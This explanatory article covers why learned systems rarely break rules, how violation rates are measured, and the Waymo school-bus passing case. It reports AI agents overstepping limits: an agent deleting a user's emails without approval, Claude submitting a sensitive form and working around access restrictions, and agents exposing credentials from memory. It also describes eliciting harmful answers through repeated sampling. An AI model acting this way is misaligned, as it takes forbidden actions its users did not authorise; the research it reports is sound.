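# Rare rule violations in learned systems: why they occur, how they are measured, and when they can be tolerated

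## What is a rare rule violation?

A rare rule violation is an action that breaks a stated rule, taken by a learned system that almost always obeys it. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data or rewards rather than from a programmer's explicit instructions. Examples include language models such as those behind ChatGPT, AI agents, which are language models that can act by sending mail or running programs, and the software that drives a robotaxi. A robotaxi may drive well almost everywhere and still pass a stopped school bus. Such violations are hard to find in testing because they seldom happen, but they are hard to avoid in wide use because there are so many chances for them to occur.

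### The objective and the rule

Developers train a system towards a main objective and judge it by its average results, but a rule must hold for every action, regardless of how the action affects the objective.

Suppose an email assistant's objective is a tidy inbox, and its rule is to delete nothing without the owner's approval. It handles 100,000 messages, files 99,000 of them where the owner wants them, and deletes one signed contract without asking. It scores 99% on the objective, which most owners would call excellent, but it has also broken the rule, and filing other messages correctly doesn't restore the contract.

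Something close to this happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that she connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her real inbox and told it to suggest deletions but do nothing until she said so. The same workflow had worked as intended for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was much larger, and the system apparently lost the instruction when it compressed the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent began deleting emails, and Yue had to run to her computer to stop it.

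Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the formal version of the distinction. Their field is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives numerical rewards. The usual goal is to maximise the expected total reward,

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over all the runs that could occur. If the reward favours speed, a car may learn to drive dangerously fast. One remedy is to give each step a cost cₜ as well and to cap the average total:

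E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

A stricter constraint caps the cost at every step of every run: cₜ ≤ w for all t. Only this cap is a rule in the sense above. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a robot that holds a glass and may let go only over a stable surface. Suppose each drop has a cost of 1, the discount is ignored, and the permitted average d is 0.001. A robot that drops one glass in a thousand runs then satisfies the cap on the average, even though it has broken the rule. The two constraints are equivalent only if d is exactly zero.

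Companies write rules of this kind for language models too. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of hard rules that neither users nor outside developers can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. Writing a hard rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that many rare situations appear only when models are used at scale, and that no training process covers them all. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists some lapses by Claude models. In one group of cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In another, it worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

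The same contrast appears in how people measure performance. Average-case performance is how well a system does over typical situations, and worst-case performance is how badly it can do in any one of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, warns that a model's average can improve smoothly while the model still fails catastrophically on rare safety-critical cases. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that clean reference evidence cut the mean rate of high-risk errors per question from 12.0% to 2.6%. But the serious errors clustered in a few questions, which the mean does not show. All 34 models got the worst question wrong, and 33 of them made a high-risk error on it. Several questions had high-risk error rates above 60% even after averaging over six ways of running the models.

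### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A violation can be rare because the situation that triggers it is rare. Wu and Hilton (2024) isolated this case in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They had small language models always output the token (a word or piece of a word) with the highest score, so the same input always gave the same output and only the choice of input was random. They chose outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each input distribution.

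A violation can also be rare in an ordinary situation, because language models in normal use pick their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a single sampled response to it contains the violation, and it can be tiny without being zero.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that testing one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. They used 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people out of their bank details, without wording designed to get around safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its top-scoring answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose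 from 0.3% to 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B started at 1.6%, like Llama, but reached 63.9%, so a test with one answer per request would have missed a difference between the two models.

Grading error may explain some of the rise. An automated judge scored the answers, and if it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, that alone would mark about 63% of the requests. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made fewer such errors than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

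The overall violation rate combines both kinds of rarity. It is the sum, over all possible inputs, of the chance that the input arrives multiplied by its elicitation probability. A system that always violates a rule on one input in a million therefore has the same rate as a system that violates it one time in a million on every input. Repeatedly sampling the same test prompts will eventually expose the second system's random lapses, but finding the first system's rare trigger requires new prompts. Switching off the randomness could eliminate the random lapses but would not remove the trigger.

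Real models fall somewhere in between. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without any attempt at trickery, the estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand when the request was paraphrased.

### A rate needs a denominator

The violation rate is the number of violations divided by the number of opportunities, so interpreting it requires knowing what counts as an opportunity. Suppose one in 10,000 messages presents the email assistant with a situation where deleting something looks useful, and it deletes without approval in one of every hundred such situations. Its violation rate is then one per hundred relevant situations, or one per million messages. Both figures are correct, but the second makes the assistant seem safer.

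The reported rate of an event can depend heavily on the unit being counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear among 0.07% of users active in a given week, but in only 0.01% of messages. Both figures measure how often these situations arise, not how often the model handles them badly. To measure mistakes, OpenAI tested the updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, and it met the desired standard 92% of the time. Multiplying the 8% failure rate by 0.01% gives eight bad responses per million messages, which is probably an overestimate because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to draw bad responses. OpenAI also says that the test's error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

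Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, which describes a model from April 2026, reports that earlier versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognise as disallowed in under 0.001% of interactions during internal testing. SmarterArticles cites research from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. These two rates of AI systems overstepping their permissions can't be compared directly, because a test run can contain many actions, the two tests counted different kinds of misconduct, and the mix of tasks was different.

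That mix is the reference distribution, the specified set of situations, with their frequencies, over which someone defines a violation rate. Wu and Hilton estimate the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution D leads the model to the unwanted output, which is undefined without D. Changing D can also change the rate while the system stays the same. If the owner of the email assistant asks it to clear out an old archive, and tempting deletions rise from one message in 10,000 to one in 100, the violation rate per message rises a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in 10,000. Researchers call such a change distribution shift. It can happen innocently, as when Yue moved from a small inbox to a big one, or because somebody looks for inputs that make a model misbehave.

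### The arithmetic of scale

Let p be the violation rate per action and n the number of actions. The expected number of violations is n × p. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that takes a million actions a day and violates the rule at a rate of one per million averages one violation a day. Its chance of at least one violation is about 63% on a given day and 99.9% over a week.

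| Actions per day, at one violation per million | Expected violations per day | Chance of at least one that day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

In the upper rows, the chance of at least one violation is nearly equal to the expected number of violations, and people often use one for the other. This approximation fails once n × p is no longer small. For the million-a-day case, Angell and colleagues correctly give the expected number as one a day, but in a footnote they use the approximation and get a 100% chance of at least one violation, when the correct figure is 63%.

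*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to compare a test with real use. Suppose that one prompt in 100 million makes a chat model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has only about a 1% chance of including one, while ten billion prompts in real use would include about a hundred. Running many copies of a model also raises the chance of a violation. In the theoretical model of *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), when M copies decide at once, the chance that at least one commits a violation is roughly M times the chance for a single copy.

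These calculations assume, for simplicity, that violations are independent. If a news story prompts thousands of people to ask the same odd question on the same afternoon, violations will cluster. The long-run average will still be n × p, but there will be more days with no violations and some days with far more than usual.

### Catching violations

Counting violations requires a detector, which is any person, program or model that labels actions as violations or not. A detector can miss a violation, or it can raise a false alarm over an action that broke no rule. Suppose a detector checks a million messages, of which 100 contain a violation. It catches 90 of those 100 and also flags 1% of the rest.

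| | Violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alarm | 90 caught | 9,999 false alarms |
| Detector stays silent | 10 missed | 989,901 correctly passed |

Recall is the share of all violations that the detector catches, 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real violations, 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%. Precision is this low, even though the detector is right about 99% of harmless messages, because harmless messages are so much more common than violations. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company says it has to accept some false alarms to get useful recall.

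Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is not a useful measure of a detector when violations are rare. The detector in the table is about 99.0% accurate, while one that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate with a recall of zero.

These errors affect any violation rate calculated from the detector's output. Counting every alarm in the example would overstate the number of violations about a hundredfold. If reviewers checked the alarms and counted only real violations, they would find 90 and miss the other 10.

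### Accepting a rate or catching every case

With enough use, any violation rate above zero will produce violations. Lowering the rate or raising the recall takes money and effort, and often makes the system less useful. A developer, operator or regulator therefore has to decide whether a small violation rate is acceptable or whether somebody must catch every case. A small rate is plainly tolerable when the violation is a misfiled newsletter. Wu and Hilton describe the opposite extreme, behaviour so catastrophic that even one occurrence in deployment is unacceptable. They argue that developers cannot rely on ordinary training to make such behaviour rare enough, since a system may receive far more inputs in use than in training. Most rules fall between those extremes, and whether a small rate is acceptable for them depends partly on the stakes of a single decision and partly on how well anyone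 can know the rate.

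## Why did robotaxis keep passing stopped school buses?

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. The Austin school district counted 24 violations of that rule by robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, between August 2025 and mid-January 2026. Some of these came after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. Waymo says the autumn violations happened because a feature that keeps its cars out of other vehicles' way sometimes overrode the stop for a bus. In at least one later case, a human assistant wrongly answered a stopped car's question, and the car drove on. Nobody has published the causes of the other violations, or how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered.

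### From Atlanta to the safety recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo with no safety operator aboard approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street on the bus's right. It stopped, then pulled around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm on the other side. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that a local station, WXIA-TV, aired video of a Waymo driving around a school bus that month.

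The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, opened an inquiry on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only the Atlanta incident and gives media reports as the reason for the inquiry. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

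The Atlanta case led officials in Austin to review footage from their own school buses, where they found 19 violations by Waymo cars. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates them between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) told Waymo that the company's cars were averaging 1.5 violations a week. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's letter on one case, in which a car drove past a bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car and while the student was still in the road.

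Waymo's engineers had meanwhile found a fault. The company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces it to a software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that stopped them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. As a result, it sometimes classified a robotaxi waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The feature then moved the robotaxi forward while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

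Waymo's fix made the cars prioritize staying stopped for the bus over keeping out of the way. On 30 October the company decided to release the fix outside its normal schedule, and it installed it on every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

On 5 November, the day the rollout began, Waymo assured the district in a letter that updates were in place. Five of the 19 violations came after the letter, and the district took them as evidence that the updates were not working. But all five happened by 14 November, when some cars may still have been running the old software. Waymo's assurance was premature, but we can't tell from those five violations whether the new software worked.

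An incident on 1 December is better evidence because the rollout had finished two weeks earlier. In Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, the district describes video of a Waymo passing a bus while students were boarding. The bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute.

By then, federal officials were asking about a safety recall, a manufacturer's formal correction of a defective product. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. She asked whether the company had a fix, whether it would file a safety recall for it, and whether it would stop running cars at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. Waymo refused to stop running cars at those times. A pause would have immediately reduced encounters with stopped buses, whether or not the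 fix worked.

Waymo announced the safety recall of 3,067 vehicles on 5 December and filed it on 10 December. The filing did not change how the vehicles drove, because Waymo owned all of them and had finished updating them on 17 November.

### The incident of 12 January 2026

In December, Waymo tested its software with the district's buses in Austin, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). The violations continued in January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes but cannot enforce them, opened its own investigation on 23 January. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) gives a preliminary account of one case.

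At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

1. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
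3. The Waymo's software sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right.
5. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus, which still had its stop arms out, and the car behind followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus, and the Waymo was the only one without a human driver. None crashed. Two days later, another Waymo passed a bus on a route for students with special needs.

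Some press reports made claims about the cause that the NTSB had not made. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, wrote that the passing cars had prompted the Waymo's question. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) presented the assistant's mistake as an official finding. The NTSB had given only the order of events and was still determining the probable cause.

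### What was learned and what was designed

In the autumn violations, the learned part was probably the prediction of what other road users would do. Developers usually train such software on recorded driving, though Waymo does not explain in its filing how its method works. Engineers deliberately designed the feature that moved the cars forward. Waymo says this feature was in the software before August without causing this behaviour, so the fault lay in its combination with the predictions. Engineers had also left the feature able to override a stop for a school bus, and the November update changed which took priority.

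The January incident had a different mix of causes. The car did stop, and the software then requested help in recognising a bus with its signals on, a kind of task that developers also usually train software to do. But a person gave the wrong answer, and people had designed the system to let the car leave on the basis of that answer. Almost six weeks earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA had asked what criteria the software or a remote assistant used to decide that a car could proceed despite a stopped bus.

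Better training might have made the question unnecessary, but it would not have corrected a wrong answer. The November update might have fixed the fault it was written for without removing this second cause of the same violation. An outside observer could not tell the two causes apart, because both result in a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus.

The August release cannot have caused violations that came before it, so there may be a third cause. Education Week (2026) reported in January that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations by Waymo cars since May 2025. Waymo's engineers found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing buses with a stop arm out, which suggests the earlier rate was not zero.

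### Who caught the violations

Austin detected the violations mainly through school bus cameras meant to catch human drivers. Every school bus in the district carries several, and the system automatically sends footage of apparent violations to a contractor, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* describes. The district's assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo, so they had reported none of the violations that the cameras caught. Austin recorded thousands of illegal passes that school year, nearly all by human drivers, and the bus drivers may not have thought one more was worth reporting.

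To count Waymo violations, somebody had to look for Waymos in the camera footage, and the district began looking only after the Atlanta case. It learned of three of the 19 violations after 18 November, although the last of the 19 had happened on 14 November.

The published counts cover different things:

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin ISD | Filmed violations | 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 |
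| Austin ISD | All violations | August 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 24 |
| Atlanta's schools | Recorded violations | May 2025 to January 2026 | 9 |
| Waymo | Citations it linked to the August fault | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |

These figures are all minimums. Even in Austin, the bus cameras are meant to catch vehicles that pass while the stop arm is out, but NHTSA's inquiry also covers cars that pass as the arm begins to extend. Where buses have no cameras, a violation may leave no public record unless a bystander films it, so a lack of reports from other cities is weak evidence that the cars passed fewer stopped buses there.

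Waymo is in a better position to count violations because its cars record their surroundings, so it can in principle search its own data for encounters that no bus camera caught. It found at least one case through what it calls field monitoring. On 22 September, the date of the Atlanta incident, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo does not say where this happened, but it treats the incident as the first known result of the August fault. NHTSA asked Waymo how it had learned of each incident, and the answer would help show how many violations the company finds on its own.

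### Was it rare?

The natural denominator for a violation rate is the number of encounters with stopped school buses. In December, NHTSA also asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo had until 20 January to reply, and its answer is not public.

Austin's 1.5 violations a week can't be converted into a violation rate without a count of the stopped buses Waymo's cars met there. The cars illegally passed about one in 130 if they met 200 a week, but about one in 13,000 if they met 20,000. Miles driven are a poor substitute for that count, because a car can drive all night, or all summer, without meeting a bus that is loading children.

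Waymo's comparison with human drivers has the same gap. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that, when Waymo announced the safety recall, it said the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, repeated the claim in January, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*. Neither report includes a rate to support it. Peña said in December that Waymo has 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, but that figure doesn't measure how often its cars pass stopped school buses.

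The claim could still be true. Five human drivers passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, and human drivers commit nearly all of Austin's violations, but they also do nearly all of the driving. Suppose the district had recorded 3,000 violations by mid-January, and Waymo was responsible for 24 of them, or 0.8%. Waymo's cars would then have outperformed human drivers only if they made up more than 0.8% of the vehicles that met stopped buses. Even if they did, it would remain an open question whether outperforming human drivers excuses a violation.

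Waymo also points out that none of the incidents involved a collision, and the federal documents record none. But a few dozen passes without a collision are too few to show that the risk of one is low. NHTSA and the NTSB are separately investigating a collision on 23 January in Santa Monica, California, where a Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road near a school. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her.

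### Was it fixed?

Austin's count of violations rose from 19 in mid-November to 24 in mid-January. If all five additional violations happened in that interval, the average fell from 1.5 a week to about 0.6, or closer to 0.9 if we exclude the roughly three of those nine weeks when schools were closed for holidays. Even if the true rate per school week had stayed the same, chance would produce a drop at least this large almost one time in five. A change in the number of Waymos on Austin's roads could also have hidden a real improvement or created a false one.

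On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a query into whether Waymo's fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, about three-quarters of those Waymo owns. NHTSA's main reason was that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to the Reuters report *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026).

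So the update did not end the violations, but NHTSA's statement doesn't establish that the rate stayed the same. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, while the period afterwards may cover almost a year. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) found that NHTSA had marked both its total and the number of incidents from Waymo as confidential. Austin's figures up to mid-January show the opposite pattern, with 19 violations before the fix was complete and at most five after. NHTSA must therefore be counting later or unpublished incidents, or leaving out many of the early ones.

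A query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider safety recall, but opening one does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed. Waymo said in a statement to Reuters and TechCrunch, quoted by Bot Mutiny, that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports the same claim from Reuters. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed the claim.

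If it is true, the cars may well have improved since the winter. It would also fit NHTSA's statement if most of the later incidents happened between November and March. But in Austin, a violation leads to a citation only if a camera records the pass, after which the registered owner gets a notice in the mail. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. And Waymo itself says the first known violation caused by the August software never led to a citation.

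## Why does a system trained for the right goal still break rules?

Waymo traced the autumn violations to one software release, but learned systems also break rules without a programming mistake. Some violations come from training, which optimises an average and can leave a system with a goal that matches the intended one only in familiar situations. Others arise during use, when earlier events lead a model to break a rule it otherwise follows, or when a model fails to act on a rule it can state. People can also make violations more likely by running a system many times and keeping the highest-scoring result.

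A systematic violation happens nearly every time the same situation arises, while a random one happens only occasionally in that situation. The two kinds call for different tests, as rare inputs and rare outputs do, so it matters which kind each cause produces.

### Training optimises an average

Suppose a warehouse robot must not enter an aisle where someone is standing on a ladder. This situation arises in one of every 100,000 episodes (an episode is one complete run of a task), and the robot loses 10 units of reward if it enters the aisle. On average, breaking the rule reduces its reward by 10 / 100,000 = 0.0001 units per episode. The robot could avoid violations by slowing down at every aisle, but the delay would reduce its reward by 0.001 units per episode, ten times as much. Successful training will therefore produce a robot that never slows down, because that robot gets the higher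 average reward.

A robot that recognised ladders from a distance could slow down just for them, losing almost no time on average. But it would have to learn this from very few examples. In 100,000 training episodes, there is a 37% chance that it never meets a ladder and another 37% chance that it meets only one. A larger penalty would make slowing down worthwhile, but it has no effect in a training run without ladders.

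*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. Suppose a simpler goal leads to the same behaviour as the intended one except in a share α of training situations, and the total reward in any situation lies between 0 and 1. A system that pursues the simpler goal everywhere then loses at most α in average reward. Training rarely finds the best possible system and usually ends within some margin ε of the best average reward. If α is no larger than ε, the system with the simpler goal falls inside that margin, so training can end with it, though the theorem doesn't show that it will.

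The same researchers tested the idea with a simulated mouse that earned a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. In most training mazes, the cheese lay in the top left corner. The mouse learned to go to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere, unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese in another place. When the cheese usually lay on a dish instead, separating the two in about 1% of the training mazes was enough. An agent can therefore meet such exceptions many times in training and still not learn from them.

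The researchers then changed how training chose its mazes, to favour those where the mouse fell furthest short of the best possible score. With this change, 1% was enough in the corner maze too. The reward for reaching the cheese was the same, and only the frequency of the awkward mazes had changed, which supports averaging as the cause. This method still failed in some tests when the awkward mazes were rare enough.

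Violations that come from averaging should be systematic. The warehouse robot will enter the aisle whenever someone is on a ladder there, and its violation rate is low only because people rarely climb ladders.

### The wrong goal can fit the training data

The mouse that ran to the corner is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing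 the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result.

The name "goal misgeneralization" comes from Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), who stressed in *Goal Misgeneralization* that it can happen even when the reward is correct. They also found it in a language model that had received no rewards. They gave Gopher, a large DeepMind model, ten worked examples in which the computer asked the user for two unknown values before doing the arithmetic. They instructed it to give the answer once it knew every value. When the user asked for 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

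A system can learn the wrong version of a rule in the same way. Suppose every contract in an email assistant's training arrives as an attachment. "Ask before deleting a contract" and "ask before deleting an attachment" then produce the same behaviour on contracts. If the training includes too few other attachments to distinguish the two rules, the assistant may learn the second. It will then delete a contract pasted into the body of a message without asking.

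In the CoinRun levels where the coin always lay at the end, running to the end and running to the coin earned the same reward, so more training of the same kind could not have distinguished the two goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves in general that training may produce an agent with the wrong goal when the training environment is ambiguous between two goals. Shah and colleagues attribute the outcome in such cases to the model's inductive biases (the kinds of solution it tends to learn first) and to chance, such as the random numbers that training starts from.

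More recent work suggests that the outcome is partly predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of a given shape and colour, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents on a second object. Finally, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which one it reached first.

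Nothing in training had determined how the agents should choose, but their choices were consistent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to give every object a score for each agent. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even for features that the second object lacked. Brown and Young then built a model that predicted an agent's preferences from its training history alone.

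These were small agents in toy mazes, and the details may not carry over to other systems. Brown and Young's agents usually relied more on shape than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. A developer would probably have to test which features a particular system relies on.

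Both studies suggest that the violations are systematic. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they repeated training from different random starting points, and an assistant that has learned to protect attachments will repeatedly fail to protect pasted contracts.

### Context can override a rule

A model that follows a rule in one conversation may break it in another because of what came earlier in that conversation. The agent in Summer Yue's inbox apparently lost the instruction. In three experiments from 2026, models broke rules even when they still had the information they needed to avoid doing so.

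*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that decide whether to carry out requests from a larger model, such as deleting old files. Some files were under a legal hold, so nobody was allowed to delete them. The prompt did not state this rule, so the model had to apply it after reading each file's record.

The researchers built pairs of ten-request queues. The seventh request always concerned a file under an active hold. The queues in each pair differed only in the third request, which concerned an ordinary file in one queue and a file whose hold the legal department had lifted in the other. Deleting the third file was correct in both queues. The researchers built similar pairs for refunds and software packages.

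For Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, the most affected of 13 models, the share of runs without a violation fell from 94.5% after an ordinary item to 47.1% after one with a lifted restriction. Qwen3.5-9B went from one violation in 192 runs to 45. The share fell in all 13 models, but the researchers reported each model's results at the sampling settings that produced its largest effect. When every model used the same settings, two committed no violations in either queue.

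The models seem to have carried their earlier decision over to the new item. When the researchers edited the history to show the model skipping the file with the lifted hold, the model became more likely to skip the protected file too. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. Most of the models that had to give a verdict before acting wrote that the forbidden item was allowed, so they were misapplying the rule rather than knowingly breaking it.

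These violations were partly systematic, since they still occurred when the models always chose their highest-scoring output instead of sampling at random. Tian and colleagues also sent the same request ten times, each time in a new session. On new items, Qwen3.5-4B had a violation rate of at least 24% per request after a precedent. If every item had carried that risk, ten requests would have produced at least one violation about 94% of the time. The measured figure was 45%, so the model released some items often and others almost never.

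*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether agents overlook a rule that a user stated much earlier. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. After some unrelated conversation, the user asks the agent to resume tidying. The researchers wrote 103 scenarios and ran each one five times in four versions, varying the length of the conversation and whether the user repeated the rule. The table gives the share of runs in which GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule.

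| | User repeats the rule | Rule appears only earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversation | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long conversation | 1.0% | 12.4% |

All seven models broke the rule more often when the conversation was long and the user did not repeat the rule, at rates from 8.9% to 31.1%. Neither condition alone made violations more common. The long conversations contained only about 6,000 tokens, far fewer than current models can read at once, so the models could still read the rule. The researchers designed these scenarios to make a violation possible, and the rate over everything an agent does would be much lower.

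GPT-5.5 tended to fail in the same scenarios. Shen and colleagues measured how often it obeyed the repeated rule but broke the unrepeated one, and found a rate of 11.5% (95% interval 6.4% to 17.1%). The interval would have been about half as wide if the five runs of each scenario had been independent. Its width is close to what we would expect if GPT-5.5 failed either all five runs of a scenario or none.

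The researchers also prove that a small risk can accumulate without the usual assumption that violations are independent. If the chance of a violation at each opportunity is at least ε, whatever has happened before, then the chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. An agent that repeats one safe kind of task may not meet this condition, because its risk could be close to zero. The result is more relevant to an agent that keeps receiving new kinds of work.

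An agent's memory can have a similar effect over weeks or months. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu et al., 2026) gives the example of a medical office assistant that stores notes about one diabetic patient and later includes them in a reply to another. Counting violations over time would not show that memory was responsible. When the researchers ran an email agent on a mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations accumulated even for an agent without memory, because the mail itself was becoming more sensitive.

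To isolate the effect of memory, researchers saved copies of an agent's memory at different stages and tested the agent on the same 40 requests with each copy. They counted a violation only if the same model answered safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to something stored. In the two simulated offices, agents that searched widely through old records reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while an agent that kept only recent records usually stayed between 10% and 20%. The rise in violations as memory grew largely persisted when the researchers shuffled the stored interactions, so the amount of stored content mattered more than its order.

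Those rates come from requests that had already caused a violation in a pilot test, so they do not measure how common violations are in ordinary use. Randomly chosen requests produced the same upward trend at lower rates. The researchers found a similar trend in OpenClaw, the agent Yue used, and in a related system called SecLaw. The agents exposed passwords and other credentials more often as unrelated notes filled the memory, and none flagged the problem.

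When an agent has memory, a request combines with what the agent has stored to trigger a violation. The same request can be safe in the first week and unsafe in the third month, so a test of a newly installed agent may be weak evidence of how one that has been running for a year will behave.

### Knowing a rule is not the same as acting on it

A developer might check whether a model knows a rule by asking it to apply the rule to a written case. Qin and Zhao (2026), in *R2A-Sales*, compared this kind of test with behaviour. They paired 912 single questions about sales rules with 912 conversations of up to six turns, in which the model had to act as a sales agent with simulated customers under the same rules. The model had the rules available in both cases.

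Eight models answered between 89.9% and 99.1% of the questions correctly, but only 3.0% to 17.3% of their conversations counted as safe. On one question, GPT-5 mini correctly separated a confirmed tuition price from unverified fees. In the matching conversation, it offered again to verify the list of fees after the customer had asked it to stop selling.
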